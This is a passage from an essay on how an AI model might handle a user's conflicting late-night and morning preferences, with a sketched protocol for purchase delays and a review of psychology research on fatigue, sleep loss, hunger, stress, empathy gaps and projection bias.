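Helen is always in one of her states when she makes a rule about which state should govern. If she decides at eight in the morning that her morning preferences should control the shopping, she is making that decision in the state it favors. Asking which state she should decide in raises the same problem, because she has to answer that question in one of her states too.

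Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's answer depends on an enduring person who manages all her selves. Schelling thinks such a manager exists in ordinary cases, where people plan for moods they aren't in, but not in cases of real conflict, where he sees only selves that take turns in command. He also admits that he isn't an impartial judge between them, since he writes only when he is awake.

A rule that looks neutral may still leave the designer deciding which state governs. Suppose the assistant adopts Phone Dashboard's approach, so that every change to the shopping block takes effect the next day, whichever state the person is in when requesting it. At 00:14 on Tuesday Helen asks to lift the block, and at 8:00 she asks to put it back. The result depends on when the designer has the new day start. If it starts at midnight, the morning request is the last one before the changeover, so the block stays.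 If it starts at 6 a.m., each night's request comes last, and the block is off by the following midnight.

The assistant can ask Helen the same question in both states, and if she wants the block each time, nobody has to rank the states. If her answers differ, the assistant can often choose an action that keeps both options open. Waiting until morning to buy a flight, for example, usually leaves her free to buy it or not, which buying a nonrefundable ticket doesn't. This approach ranks actions by how easily she can undo them, without ranking her states. These methods don't remove the problem entirely, since waiting has drawbacks and some rule has to apply before Helen has said anything.

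The other objection is practical. People who are already tired don't want more questions, and like the tired witnesses in Loewenstein's example, they may agree to things just to make the questions stop. The assistant needs a reason to think each question is worth the trouble, and a simple test is

p × L × n > c

where p is the chance that her answer will change what the assistant does, L is how much a mistake costs her each time, n is how many times the assistant would repeat it, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose a question costs Helen 1 unit, an answer of the wrong length costs her 2.2, and there is a 10% chance that the assistant has misread her. For tonight's answer, asking is worth 0.1 × 2.2 × 1 = 0.22 units, so it should just answer. For a permanent rule that would affect thirty mornings, asking is worth 6.6 units, so it should ask. It can also wait until morning to do so, because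 the rule makes no difference to her mornings before then.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats asking about a preference as a way of changing it, because people partly construct their preferences as they answer. If the assistant asks Helen every morning whether she really wanted last night's short answers, she may start to think something was wrong with them. This is another reason to ask only once, in neutral words.

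### A protocol for the late-night user

The protocol an assistant could use for Helen is a sketch, and the phone experiments are the closest thing to a test of it.

One morning, the assistant shows Helen that she often buys things after midnight, and she tells it to stop her. It asks what she means, and they agree that a purchase can go through if she can cancel it for free the next morning. Anything else waits until nine, except for transport home and medicine, and the rule expires after three months unless she renews it. A few nights later, when she isn't trying to buy anything, the assistant shows her the rule again and asks whether she accepts it, so that she can also object while tired, before the rule blocks something she wants.

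Suppose she does accept it. The table shows how the assistant handles some requests at 00:14.

| Request | That night | Afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recipe in three sentences | Gives three sentences | Treats it as a night-time preference |
| "Keep every answer short from now on" | Keeps answers short until morning | Asks once whether to do so in the daytime |
| A £60 jacket that ships at noon | Places the order | Reminds her at nine that she can cancel |
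| A £200 nonrefundable flight | Saves the details and holds the fare if possible | Asks her at nine |
| A taxi home | Books it | No follow-up |
| "Turn off the shopping rule" | Keeps the rule for the night | Asks her about it in the morning |

The jacket counts as reversible only because she can cancel before it ships. If she had to repack it and take it to a post office, she might keep a jacket she didn't want, so the assistant should treat that order more like the flight.

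Deciding whether to buy the flight is harder if the airline won't hold the fare. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Helen won't take the trip, and a 10% chance that the fare will rise by £50 before nine. Buying now would lose her an average of 0.3 × £200 = £60, and waiting would lose her an average of 0.1 × £50 = £5, so it makes sense to wait. But if it is the last seat that would get her to her sister's wedding, waiting could make her miss the wedding, which she couldn't undo. Her rule should let her override the block in such cases, perhaps after a 20-minute delay and a question about why the purchase can't wait.

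When she asks to turn off the rule, her states conflict again. If she still wants the full block in the morning, the assistant can look for the strongest restriction she accepts at both times. Perhaps at midnight she objects to waiting until nine but would accept a 20-minute wait, and in the morning she thinks 20 minutes is better than nothing. The assistant can then replace the block with a 20-minute delay on all nonrefundable purchases. If she accepts no restriction at midnight but insists on one every morning, the assistant should tell her so and show her what she bought on those nights and how much of it she kept.

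## How much fatigue, sleep loss, stress and intoxication change choices

Helen's shopping rule is useful only if being up late changes what she buys. Psychologists have run many experiments on tiredness and similar states, some of which test accuracy, such as whether a sleepy person still notices a signal or works out the odds of a bet. Others test what people want, such as whether they would take $20 today or wait for $30. In the choice model, less accuracy means a lower β and a change in wants means a different r, so a big effect on someone's reaction times doesn't show that their preferences have changed.

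Most of these studies report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among people. A similar measure, g, corrects for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A random person from the higher-scoring group scores above a random person from the other group 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and 71% of the time at d = 0.8.

### Decision fatigue

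Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people, so they take less care over later ones. The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings, where judges were much more likely to release prisoners they saw in the morning or after a food break. The researchers thought the order of the cases was close to random, and suggested that tired judges fell back on the status quo. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics argued mainly that the effect was smaller than it looked, that an unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and that later studies of judges had mixed results.

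Studies of doctors and nurses are just as mixed. In their *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (2025), Maier, Powell and colleagues covered 82 publications and found significant decision fatigue in 45% of the quantitative tests. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so most of these results must have another cause, but it may not be fatigue. Researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently, and almost any change over a shift can look like evidence of it. A tired nurse's calls might get shorter because she asks fewer questions, or longer because she thinks more slowly.

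To avoid choosing hypotheses or analyses to fit the results, Andersson and colleagues had a journal accept their hypotheses and analysis plan before they had access to the data. The data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line and 174 nurses. On each call, a nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to see someone, on a five-point scale. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because sending someone to a doctor is the safe option, and that they would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

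Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. This rise fits the first prediction, but the mix of calls also changes over the day, partly because local clinics close, so the later callers may be sicker. A learner that infers Helen's tiredness from the time of day has the same problem, since she may ask about different things at midnight.

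Andersson and colleagues compared morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., when the shifts overlap. The phone system assigns calls to them in an essentially random order. On average, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been at work for 0.6 hours and had taken about 4. Across some 9,600 calls, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher (d = 0.05), and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher. For a nurse who gives her usual rating half the time, that is a rise to 51.7%. The margins of error allow for effects as large as d = 0.10 and a rise to 54.5%.

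A second test compared calls just before and just after a break, in stretches where the nurse had hardly paused between calls. Both differences were the opposite of what decision fatigue would produce. Nurses were slightly less likely to give their usual rating before the break than after it.

In the main result, all four Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored "no effect" over "some effect" by more than 22 to 1. These ratios overstate the evidence for no effect because the "some effect" hypothesis allowed for effects larger than the whole rating scale, and a hypothesis that covers such a wide range predicts any realistic result badly. If it had been limited to effects of around d = 0.2, the size the researchers set out to detect, the Bayes factor for urgency in the overlapping shifts would be roughly even. The margins of error are better evidence. They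 rule out anything like the effect that Persson, one of the researchers, had helped find earlier at an orthopedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

The study is limited evidence about Helen. Taking calls for six hours during the day differs from being awake at midnight, and nobody asked the nurses how tired they were or checked whether their ratings were right. A nurse who got more careless would match her usual rating less often, which could hide some drift toward it.

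Radiologists offer a better test of accuracy, because it often becomes clear later whether a patient had cancer. People's performance on laboratory tasks such as watching a radar screen changes the longer they watch, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) define it as finding fewer of the real targets or raising fewer false alarms. A radiologist who becomes more reluctant to flag anything will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even if she can still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. Similarly, a reward model trained on ratings from someone who becomes reluctant to call anything harmful would miss more harmful responses and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones.

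In 2019, *Fatigue in radiology* found very little research connecting measures of fatigue to how many abnormalities radiologists detect or how many errors they make. Kleinberg and colleagues reasonably worry about software that learns from diagnoses made at the end of a long shift, but there is too little evidence for a designer to calculate a correction factor.

### Ego depletion

A designer might also discount Helen's evening choices because she has spent the day resisting temptation and concentrating on dull work. This reasoning relies on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect at d = 0.62, but a 2016 replication across many laboratories found d = 0.04. Defenders of the theory objected that the replication's tasks were not typical of the field.

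Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, answered that objection by having depletion experts propose the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In some laboratories, people wrote about a trip for five minutes, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then everyone made estimates, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. In the others, people crossed out the letter e in a text, following either a simple or a complicated rule, and then worked on tracing puzzles, most of them unsolvable. The harder first task lowered later performance by d = 0.06, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.3, which is a fairer comparison than the one in the Swedish study.

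The researchers excluded 30% of the participants under rules they had set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but still tiny.

Exploratory analyses suggested a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. This may be meaningful, because the hard task didn't tire people much; average fatigue was 3.3 on a seven-point scale after the hard version and 2.9 after the easy one. But people rated their fatigue after the second task, so struggling with the puzzles may have made some of them feel more tired. The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes of effort has little effect on self-control, though it is weak evidence about self-control at the end of a long day. It also measured persistence and estimation rather than preferences.

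### Sleep loss

Sleep loss clearly makes people less attentive, but its effect on their decisions is less consistent. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found worse decisions after sleep loss and six found no significant effect. In one study, people took fewer risks after 29.5 hours awake. The review doesn't combine the results into an average effect, and counting studies is a crude method when most had fewer than 75 participants.

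Results varied by task. Three of the six null results came from economic tasks, such as deciding how long to wait for a reward. In a German experiment with 29 people, a night without sleep did not change their attitude to risk, but it led them to base their choices on simpler information. Sleeping five to six hours a night for a week made people cheat more on two tests of honesty.

Sleep loss may also change men's and women's choices in opposite directions. In an Italian experiment, men took more risks after a sleepless night than when rested, and women took fewer. In an Australian experiment, women became more cautious about gains, and men became more willing to gamble when they could only lose. These experiments had only 32 and 47 participants, so the difference between the sexes may not replicate. If it does, an average across both sexes would show little change, and a correction based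 on that average would be inaccurate for both.

Sleep on earlier nights matters as well as last night's. In two of three studies that compared several short nights with one sleepless night, the short nights impaired people more. If Helen has slept badly for weeks, an assistant that has only yesterday's bedtime could underestimate how impaired she is.

In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. In each session, the students bet on a die 18 times. They could bet on a single number to win or lose 1,000 yuan, or on two, three or four numbers for smaller stakes. Betting on one number loses an average of 667 yuan per throw, while betting on four gains 33. The students made more of the bets that lose money on average after 20, 32 and 36 hours awake. Slower reactions on an attention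 test accounted for part of the change, which suggests that some of the extra risk-taking came from inattention rather than a stronger preference for risk.

Boredom with the game could explain some of the apparent effect of sleep loss. The students also became less likely to switch to a safer bet after losing a bad one, and this began at three in the afternoon, when they had been awake for only eight hours, as on an ordinary day. They had played the game before, and the study doesn't describe a rested group that played it equally often.

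The best evidence on what people want comes from two preregistered experiments in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity* (Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond, 2025), which compared the same people's choices in two states. In the first, 118 people spent one week trying to sleep five to six hours a night and another trying to sleep eight to nine. After the short week they felt sleepier and had about a third more lapses on an attention test, but their choices hardly changed. When asked to pick eight snacks from a display of healthy and unhealthy ones, they picked 0.08 more unhealthy snacks after the short week (margin of error 0.13 fewer to 0.29 more). They also liked the taste of unhealthy foods about as much as before.

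Their patience with money stayed the same too. The researchers measured impatience by k, defined as in Evans and colleagues' temptation model, with delays in days. The average k was 0.016 after normal sleep and 0.017 after short sleep. At those rates, $50 in 30 days is worth about $34 today to a rested person and $33 to a sleepy one.

In the second experiment, the closest of all to Helen's situation, 119 people did the same tasks at home, once between 3 and 5 p.m. and once between 3 and 5 a.m. At night they had about 42% more lapses of attention, but their food choices again didn't change. They were less patient about medium-sized sums, for which the average k rose from 0.018 to 0.023, lowering the present value of the same $50 from about $32 to $30. This difference didn't appear for small sums, large sums or all sums together, so it could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract describes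 it as a general effect of night.

Earlier experiments found similar results. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, reviewed research on whether people who lack something they need show more delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. In three studies of sleep loss, effects ranged from −0.21 to 0.07, where a positive number means less patience. The reviewers mention one conflicting result, in which people chose more impulsively after 21 hours awake. The delayed reward in that task was also uncertain, so people may have been reacting to the risk rather than the wait.

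### Hunger, craving and withdrawal

Sleepiness is one of Loewenstein's visceral factors, and some of the others have much larger effects. Downey and colleagues report a study by Skrynka and Vincent in which 50 students chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, once after eating and once after fasting for ten hours. Fasting made them much less patient about food (g = 1.73) and less patient about money (g = 0.84) and music downloads (g = 0.83).

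The rewards were hypothetical, and this was the only study of hungry people in the review. Results from animal experiments are less clear. Hungry pigeons were as patient as fed ones, and thirsty rats were, if anything, slightly more patient about water. Still, the larger effect on food matches the prediction of Loewenstein's account and the result of the Amsterdam snack experiment.

Smokers show a similar pattern. Going without cigarettes reliably increased their cravings, but only four of eleven studies concluded that it made them less patient, and Downey and colleagues judge the effect on patience to be small at most. In two studies that followed people through two weeks or more without cigarettes, patience didn't decline. Abstaining did change how much people wanted a cigarette, but even that effect depended on the circumstances. In one study, people who had gone a day without smoking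 became more likely to choose cigarettes now over money later. They had to stay in the laboratory for hours afterward and could smoke only the cigarettes they won. In another study, people paid to abstain became less likely to choose the cigarettes.

For opioids, the review's figure shows effects from 0.42 to 1.72, based on two experiments in which heroin users imagined being in withdrawal. They then chose between some heroin now and more of it up to four days later. Effects this large would make withdrawal one of the most powerful states measured, but the users' answers show only how they expect to choose in withdrawal, and they may be wrong. The choices also involved the drug they imagined lacking, so the results probably overstate how impatient they would be about anything else.

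The one small study of real opioid withdrawal, by Giordano and colleagues, tested 13 patients two hours after a dose of buprenorphine, a medicine that prevents withdrawal, and again after it had worn off. In withdrawal, the patients were less willing to wait for both heroin and money, at amounts from $100 to $10,000. Another 13 people started the study but dropped out or failed drug tests, so the results may not apply to people with less stable lives.

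Downey and colleagues point out that imagined or suggested states tend to produce larger effects than physical ones. Giving people false information that made them feel poor reduced their patience with money by 0.64 to 0.76, while a night without sleep had no effect. One possible reason is that the instructions draw attention to the present. A designer who asks rested users how they would choose when exhausted could therefore make much too large a correction.

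### Stress and alcohol

The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 14 effects from 11 studies and found no consistent difference between stressed people and others in their willingness to wait for a larger sum of money. The type of stress, the person's sex and whether the money was real made no difference. The result covers only brief stress and choices about money, so it doesn't show whether stress makes people more tempted by a cigarette or a slice of cake.

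Stress may make people more generous. *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress* reports an experiment in which 81 people played a dictator game, where one player decides how many tokens to give to another who has no say. Stressed players gave 37.5 tokens on average and the others gave 29.4 (d ≈ 0.45, p = 0.047). The p-value is just under the usual limit of 0.05, so another experiment might not find the same thing. Even so, a designer who assumes that stress makes people selfish could correct for it in the wrong direction.

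The evidence on alcohol suggests that it affects risk-taking but not trust. In the trial *Alcohol does not influence trust in others or oxytocin*, 56 people drank alcohol and 20 drank water. Afterward, the alcohol group was in a better mood and scored higher on a questionnaire about taking risks. Their average rise in risk-taking was 0.51 times the spread of individual changes, a measure that isn't comparable with the other effect sizes here. Compared with the water group, the effect was small and accounted for under 1% of the variation in scores. The water group presumably knew they were sober, so part of the difference may come from how people expect to feel after drinking alcohol.

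Answering a questionnaire about risks is also quite different from buying a nonrefundable flight. The trial's results don't show whether a drinker would notice the word "nonrefundable", and for Helen's October trip, noticing it matters at least as much as her willingness to take risks.

### Tired annotators

Reward models depend on people who judge text for hours, so evidence from text labeling is closer to the problem than evidence from betting on dice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After some training, the students labeled seven batches over about ten weeks, and the software recorded the time of every label.

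Their agreement fell steadily from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With five possible labels, this means any two students agreed on about 94% of the tweets at the start and 68% at the end. If the whole decline came from random slips between two labels, each student's accuracy would have fallen from about 97% to 80%, which corresponds to cutting β by more than half.

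The students also gave the same label to more tweets in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear trend for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of labeling on autopilot, but it could also mean that a student was using one label more often overall. Labels assigned at random in the proportions of the finished dataset would average runs of about 1.6 tweets, and random labels that were 60% neutral and 30% negative would average about 1.9.

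The falling agreement could have explanations other than fatigue, which the study never measured. The later batches overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines. Agreement depended most on how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Students who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and influencing each other, so the early agreement could have been too high rather than the later agreement too low.

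Speed was a poor warning sign of fatigue. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9, but most of that speedup came before agreement dropped. They also labeled the disputed tweets no faster than the others. A company that removes its raters' quickest judgments to protect against fatigue might therefore gain nothing. Asking raters to judge a few old items again would be a more direct check, because it compares each rater's judgments with their own earlier ones.

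### Which effects matter to a learner

The table roughly converts the effect sizes above into changes in how often a person picks an option, which are easier to use. The conversion assumes that she picks the option whenever her inclination toward it passes some threshold, that her inclination follows a bell curve across occasions, and that she picks the option half the time when rested. A shift of d standard deviations in her inclination then changes her share of choices from 50% to the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below d.

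| State and measure | Effect size | 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 hours of triage calls, higher urgency | 0.05 | 52% |
| A short demanding task, worse self-control | 0.06 | 52% |
| Sleep loss, less patience about money | −0.21 to 0.07 | 42% to 53% |
| Ten-hour fast, less patience about money | 0.84 | 80% |
| Ten-hour fast, less patience about food | 1.73 | 96% |
| Imagined opioid withdrawal, less patience about heroin | 0.42 to 1.72 | 66% to 96% |

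In the earlier weighting example, pooling all the choices worked better than deleting the tired ones as long as the bias was under about 12 points. By that standard, a learner should keep choices about money that people make after a hard day or too little sleep. Pooling hungry and full people's choices about food would cause large errors, at least if the result for the 50 students holds up. Craving causes the same problem as hunger when the choice involves the thing the person craves.

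Sleep loss matters more for accuracy. A third more lapses of attention is a good reason to put less trust in a sleepy rater's line-by-line comparison of two long answers, but not a reason to think she actually prefers the answer she rejected.

None of these experiments measured how long people wanted an assistant's answers to be, so applying the results to Helen is an extrapolation. But her change from 10% short answers in the morning to 90% at midnight corresponds to a d of about 2.6, larger than any effect in the table. Sleepiness barely changed people's choices about snacks or money, so it is unlikely that sleepiness alone has changed her general tastes this much. More probably, short answers suit her circumstances at midnight, or she asks for them out of habit.

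Using one discount for all impaired states, such as giving every affected choice half weight, loses information when a state has no effect and can correct too little when it has a large one. Suppose a record holds 100 rested choices and 100 affected ones. If the state changed nothing, the discount throws away information worth about 20 choices. If the state was hunger, and it raised the share of choices for crisps from 50% to 90%, weighting all choices equally overestimates the rested share by 20 points, and the discount still overestimates it by 13. The discounted estimate is also 27 points too low for the hours when the person is hungry.

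These effects differ in kind and direction as well as size, so no single number can correct for them. Hunger makes people want food, sleep loss makes them miss things, and stress may make them more generous. The same state can also affect one choice but not another. For example, smokers who crave cigarettes can remain as patient as ever about money. A designer therefore needs a separate estimate for each combination of state and type of choice, and nobody has measured one for most combinations, including tiredness and choice of answer length.

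## How well people judge one state from another

A designer could ask Helen how midnight changes her preferences, and supporters of correction would ask her at breakfast. Her answer helps only if she understands, while rested, what she is like when tired. People often misjudge this, an error psychologists call an empathy gap. Someone who isn't feeling a craving (a "cold" state) may underestimate it, and someone who is feeling it (a "hot" state) may expect it to last. People make similar errors when they remember their own behavior and when they judge other people's.

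### Predicting hunger and craving

In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, Fisher and Rangel (2013) had people bid money for snacks, some while hungry and some while full, and told them whether they would be hungry or full when they ate each one. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

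The projection-bias formula predicts this symmetry. If hunger adds an amount D to the value of a snack, the error is α × D whichever state the person is in. An error of 20 cents would mean an α of 0.4 if hunger adds 50 cents, or 0.2 if it adds a dollar. The formula also implies that the more a state changes what people want, the larger their errors about it will be. The states that change it most are also the ones a designer most needs to correct for.

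The errors came from how tasty people expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste. Their views on how healthy it was didn't seem to contribute. Fisher and Rangel therefore suggest helping people predict how food will taste to them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*. If the same holds for tiredness, an assistant would learn more by asking Helen how it feels to read four paragraphs in bed than by asking what kind of answer is good for her.

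Craving produces a similar error. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette and colleagues (2008) studied 98 smokers (the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* describes the experiment). After 12 hours without smoking, all of them held a lit cigarette that they couldn't smoke, then named the smallest payment they would accept to wait another five minutes before smoking. In an earlier session, one group had predicted this amount while craving and a second had predicted it just after smoking. A third group came only to the later session.

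Nearly half of the smokers who had predicted without a craving now asked for more money, compared with a quarter of those who had predicted with one. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 23 percentage points, so the shares alone are weak evidence. The amounts are better evidence, because the smokers who had predicted without a craving raised their prices significantly and those who had predicted with one didn't. These people had presumably craved cigarettes many times before, yet they hadn't learned to predict the effect of a craving well. Everyone was craving at the end, so the experiment tested only predictions about having a craving, not about being without one.

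Schilbach reports a smaller experiment by Badger and colleagues. Thirteen people recovering from heroin addiction, who took regular doses of buprenorphine, said how much they would pay for an extra dose. The table shows the median amounts.

| When they answered | Extra dose later that day | Extra dose next week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just after a regular dose | $50 | $35 |
| Two hours before a regular dose | $75 | $60 |

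How much someone needs an extra dose next week shouldn't depend on whether she had today's dose an hour ago, so the two figures in the last column should match. Instead they differ by $25, the same gap as in the same-day figures. Taken literally, this gives an α of 1, meaning people expect to feel next week just as they feel now. But these are medians from 13 people, and even the dose "later that day" would come after their state had changed, so the first column may contain some misprediction too. The same six researchers also ran the withdrawal study by Giordano and colleagues, which had 13 patients. The two studies may have used the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

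### Looking back, and looking at other people

An assistant that asks Helen at breakfast about last night needs her to explain what she did, rather than predict what she will do. Nordgren and colleagues studied this kind of judgment in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, with fatigue as one of the states they tested. Tired people attributed past behavior mainly to visceral factors such as tiredness, while people who weren't tired gave those factors less weight and explained the behavior in other ways, such as by the person's character. This happened whether they were judging themselves or someone else. Telling people to correct for their current state didn't help.

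So if Helen looks at her midnight requests the next morning, she may decide that she was being lazy or that she prefers short answers in general. A reminder that she was tired may not change her mind. Her explanation could also affect how she feels about herself, since people who blamed a visceral factor for a poor performance were more satisfied with it than those who blamed their own character.

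Nordgren and colleagues conclude that the people in the cold state were wrong, but the difference between the two groups' judgments shows only that they can't both be right. Deciding between them requires knowing how much the state mattered, and tiredness may often matter little. In Kakoschke and colleagues' experiment, a week of short nights hardly changed what people chose to eat. So a tired person who blames tiredness for her choice of snack may be further from the truth than a rested person who doesn't.

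Designers and reviewers have the same difficulty judging other people's states. In an experiment by Van Boven and Loewenstein, which Schilbach also describes, people at a gym read about hikers who were lost with little food or water. Those who had just exercised, and were thirsty, sympathized more with the hikers' thirst than those who hadn't yet exercised. Similarly, a well-rested reviewer reading a log of somebody's 2 a.m. requests may see carelessness where another tired person would see a sensible wish to get to bed.

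### Purchases that follow the weather

Shopping records avoid one weakness of the laboratory studies, because shoppers spend their own money and researchers can see whether they keep what they bought. Conlin and colleagues studied catalog orders for cold-weather clothing. Suppose someone orders a warm jacket on a cold evening, and the weather is 30 degrees warmer when it arrives. If she was projecting the cold into the future, she should be more likely to return the jacket than someone who ordered it on a mild day and received it in equally warm weather. Schilbach counts the study as good evidence of projection bias.

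Busse and colleagues found a similar pattern in car sales. People bought more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather, even after the researchers accounted for the time of year. Buyers also returned convertibles more often when they had bought them on a good-weather day, and four-wheel drives more often when they had bought them on a bad-weather day. These returns count against the explanation that people who have already decided on a convertible wait for a sunny day to buy it, or that they learn something useful from a test drive with the roof down, because neither would make them more likely to regret the purchase.

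Returns are an imperfect standard, because someone who gives up a convertible during a wet week may be giving the current weather too much weight, just as she did when she bought it in the sunshine. Weather is also outside the person, so applying these findings to tiredness is an extrapolation. Still, the method would suit Helen's assistant well. If she returns eight of twenty things she bought after midnight and two of twenty she bought in the morning, the designer learns more from that than from her opinion of either set of purchases. He would need to check that the two sets contain similar things, since people return clothes more often than batteries.

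Schilbach considers catalog orders and car sales relatively unimportant in themselves because buyers can often reverse them. He is more concerned about decisions such as trying an addictive drug, where someone who has never been addicted assumes she could stop whenever she liked.

### Attribution bias

Attribution bias concerns past states rather than the future ones involved in projection bias. The low rating for a film watched while tired is an example. To test for this bias, Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, randomly varied how thirsty people were before trying a new drink. They also used data on thousands of amusement park visitors to test whether pleasant weather on the last trip affected whether people said they would return, and whether they did. In both cases, people attributed to the drink or the park some of the enjoyment that came from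 their thirst or the weather.

It is slightly unclear whether this article was retracted. An index at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics labels it as retracted without giving a reason, but the economics index EconPapers lists it without that label. Loughborough University's library catalog has a second identifier for the same title, so the label may refer to a duplicate record rather than a problem with the research.

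A learner that ignores state makes the same mistake as the people in the experiment. Suppose Helen would rate lemonade 6 out of 10 and iced tea 7 when she isn't thirsty, and thirst adds 3 points to either. She usually has lemonade after a run, so she is thirsty for eight lemonades in ten but only two iced teas in ten. Her average ratings are

lemonade: 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4

iced tea: 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.6

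The learner recommends lemonade, although Helen enjoys iced tea more at any level of thirst. If it recorded her thirst with each rating, it could compare the drinks fairly.

Recording Helen's state isn't enough if she makes the mistake as well. Suppose she has had lemonade once, when thirsty, and iced tea once, when not, and that half of the boost from thirst stays attached to the lemonade in her memory. She remembers the lemonade as 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 and the iced tea as 7. The next day, when she isn't thirsty, she picks lemonade. A careful learner would label this choice "not thirsty" and assume thirst didn't affect it, but the choice still reflects her thirst from the day before. She would make the same choice if any share of the boost above a third stayed in her memory.

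This is a problem for any method that relies on rested choices. Helen might first try an assistant's detailed mode at midnight, find it exhausting, and switch it off at breakfast. She is wide awake when she switches it off, but her choice mostly reflects her experience the night before. To use that choice properly, the designer would need to know her state both when she tried the mode and when she rejected it. Alternatively, the assistant could offer her the mode again one morning and see whether she keeps it.

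A model of choice by the economist Andrei Shleifer and his coauthors explains both biases through memory. In the model, looking at an option brings similar past experiences to mind, and these give the person a starting point for valuing it. If past experiences seem more similar when the person was in the same state as now, a rested person will mostly recall times when they were rested. That would help explain how Helen could be tired every night and still misjudge being tired every morning.

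### The sexual-arousal study and its replications

The most striking and most disputed evidence for empathy gaps comes from *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006). In the study, 35 male students used laptops to answer questions about sex on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), and 24 of them answered both in an ordinary state and while highly aroused, at least a day apart. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, they averaged 88 in the ordinary state and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, they averaged 20 in the ordinary state and 45 when aroused.

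The study can't establish that the men didn't know themselves, even though changes this large seem to show it. Ariely and Loewenstein point out that they observed no behavior, so they couldn't tell which set of answers was closer to what the men would do. And the calm answers were mistaken predictions only if the men were trying to say how they would act when aroused. Otherwise each set of answers may simply report the state the men were in when they gave it.

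Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that distraction could also have affected the answers. Aroused participants had to manage photographs, an arousal scale and the questions all at once, while the others only had to answer the questions. People who are too distracted to think may answer at random, which moves their average toward the middle of the scale. On the questions where arousal should raise the score, the averages were about 36 in the ordinary state and 53 when aroused, a rise that some random answering would produce.

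Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 students of both sexes, who listened to either erotic or neutral stories. Those who heard the erotic stories said they were more likely to engage in risky or unusual sexual behavior. They were no more likely to endorse nonsexual behavior that people usually avoid for fear of what others would think, so random answering can't explain the result. But these results exclude people whom the erotic stories didn't arouse and people who were aroused without them. With everyone included, the effect was still just significant in the first experiment but not in the second (p = 0.11).

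*Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, also found an effect, but a smaller one than Ariely and Loewenstein did. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Skakoon-Sparling and colleagues in which erotic clips increased men's and women's intentions to have unprotected sex. That experiment had similar exclusions.

*Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making* (Crosby, Buss and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest failure to replicate. The researchers showed 70 people a film with six minutes of sex and another 70 a film with six minutes of nature, and kept everyone in the analysis. Five of their questions, about coercing or manipulating a date, came from the original study, where arousal had raised the answers by an average of 20 points. In the 2021 study, the group that saw the erotic film scored 2.7 points lower on these questions than the other group,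 with a margin of error from 7.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

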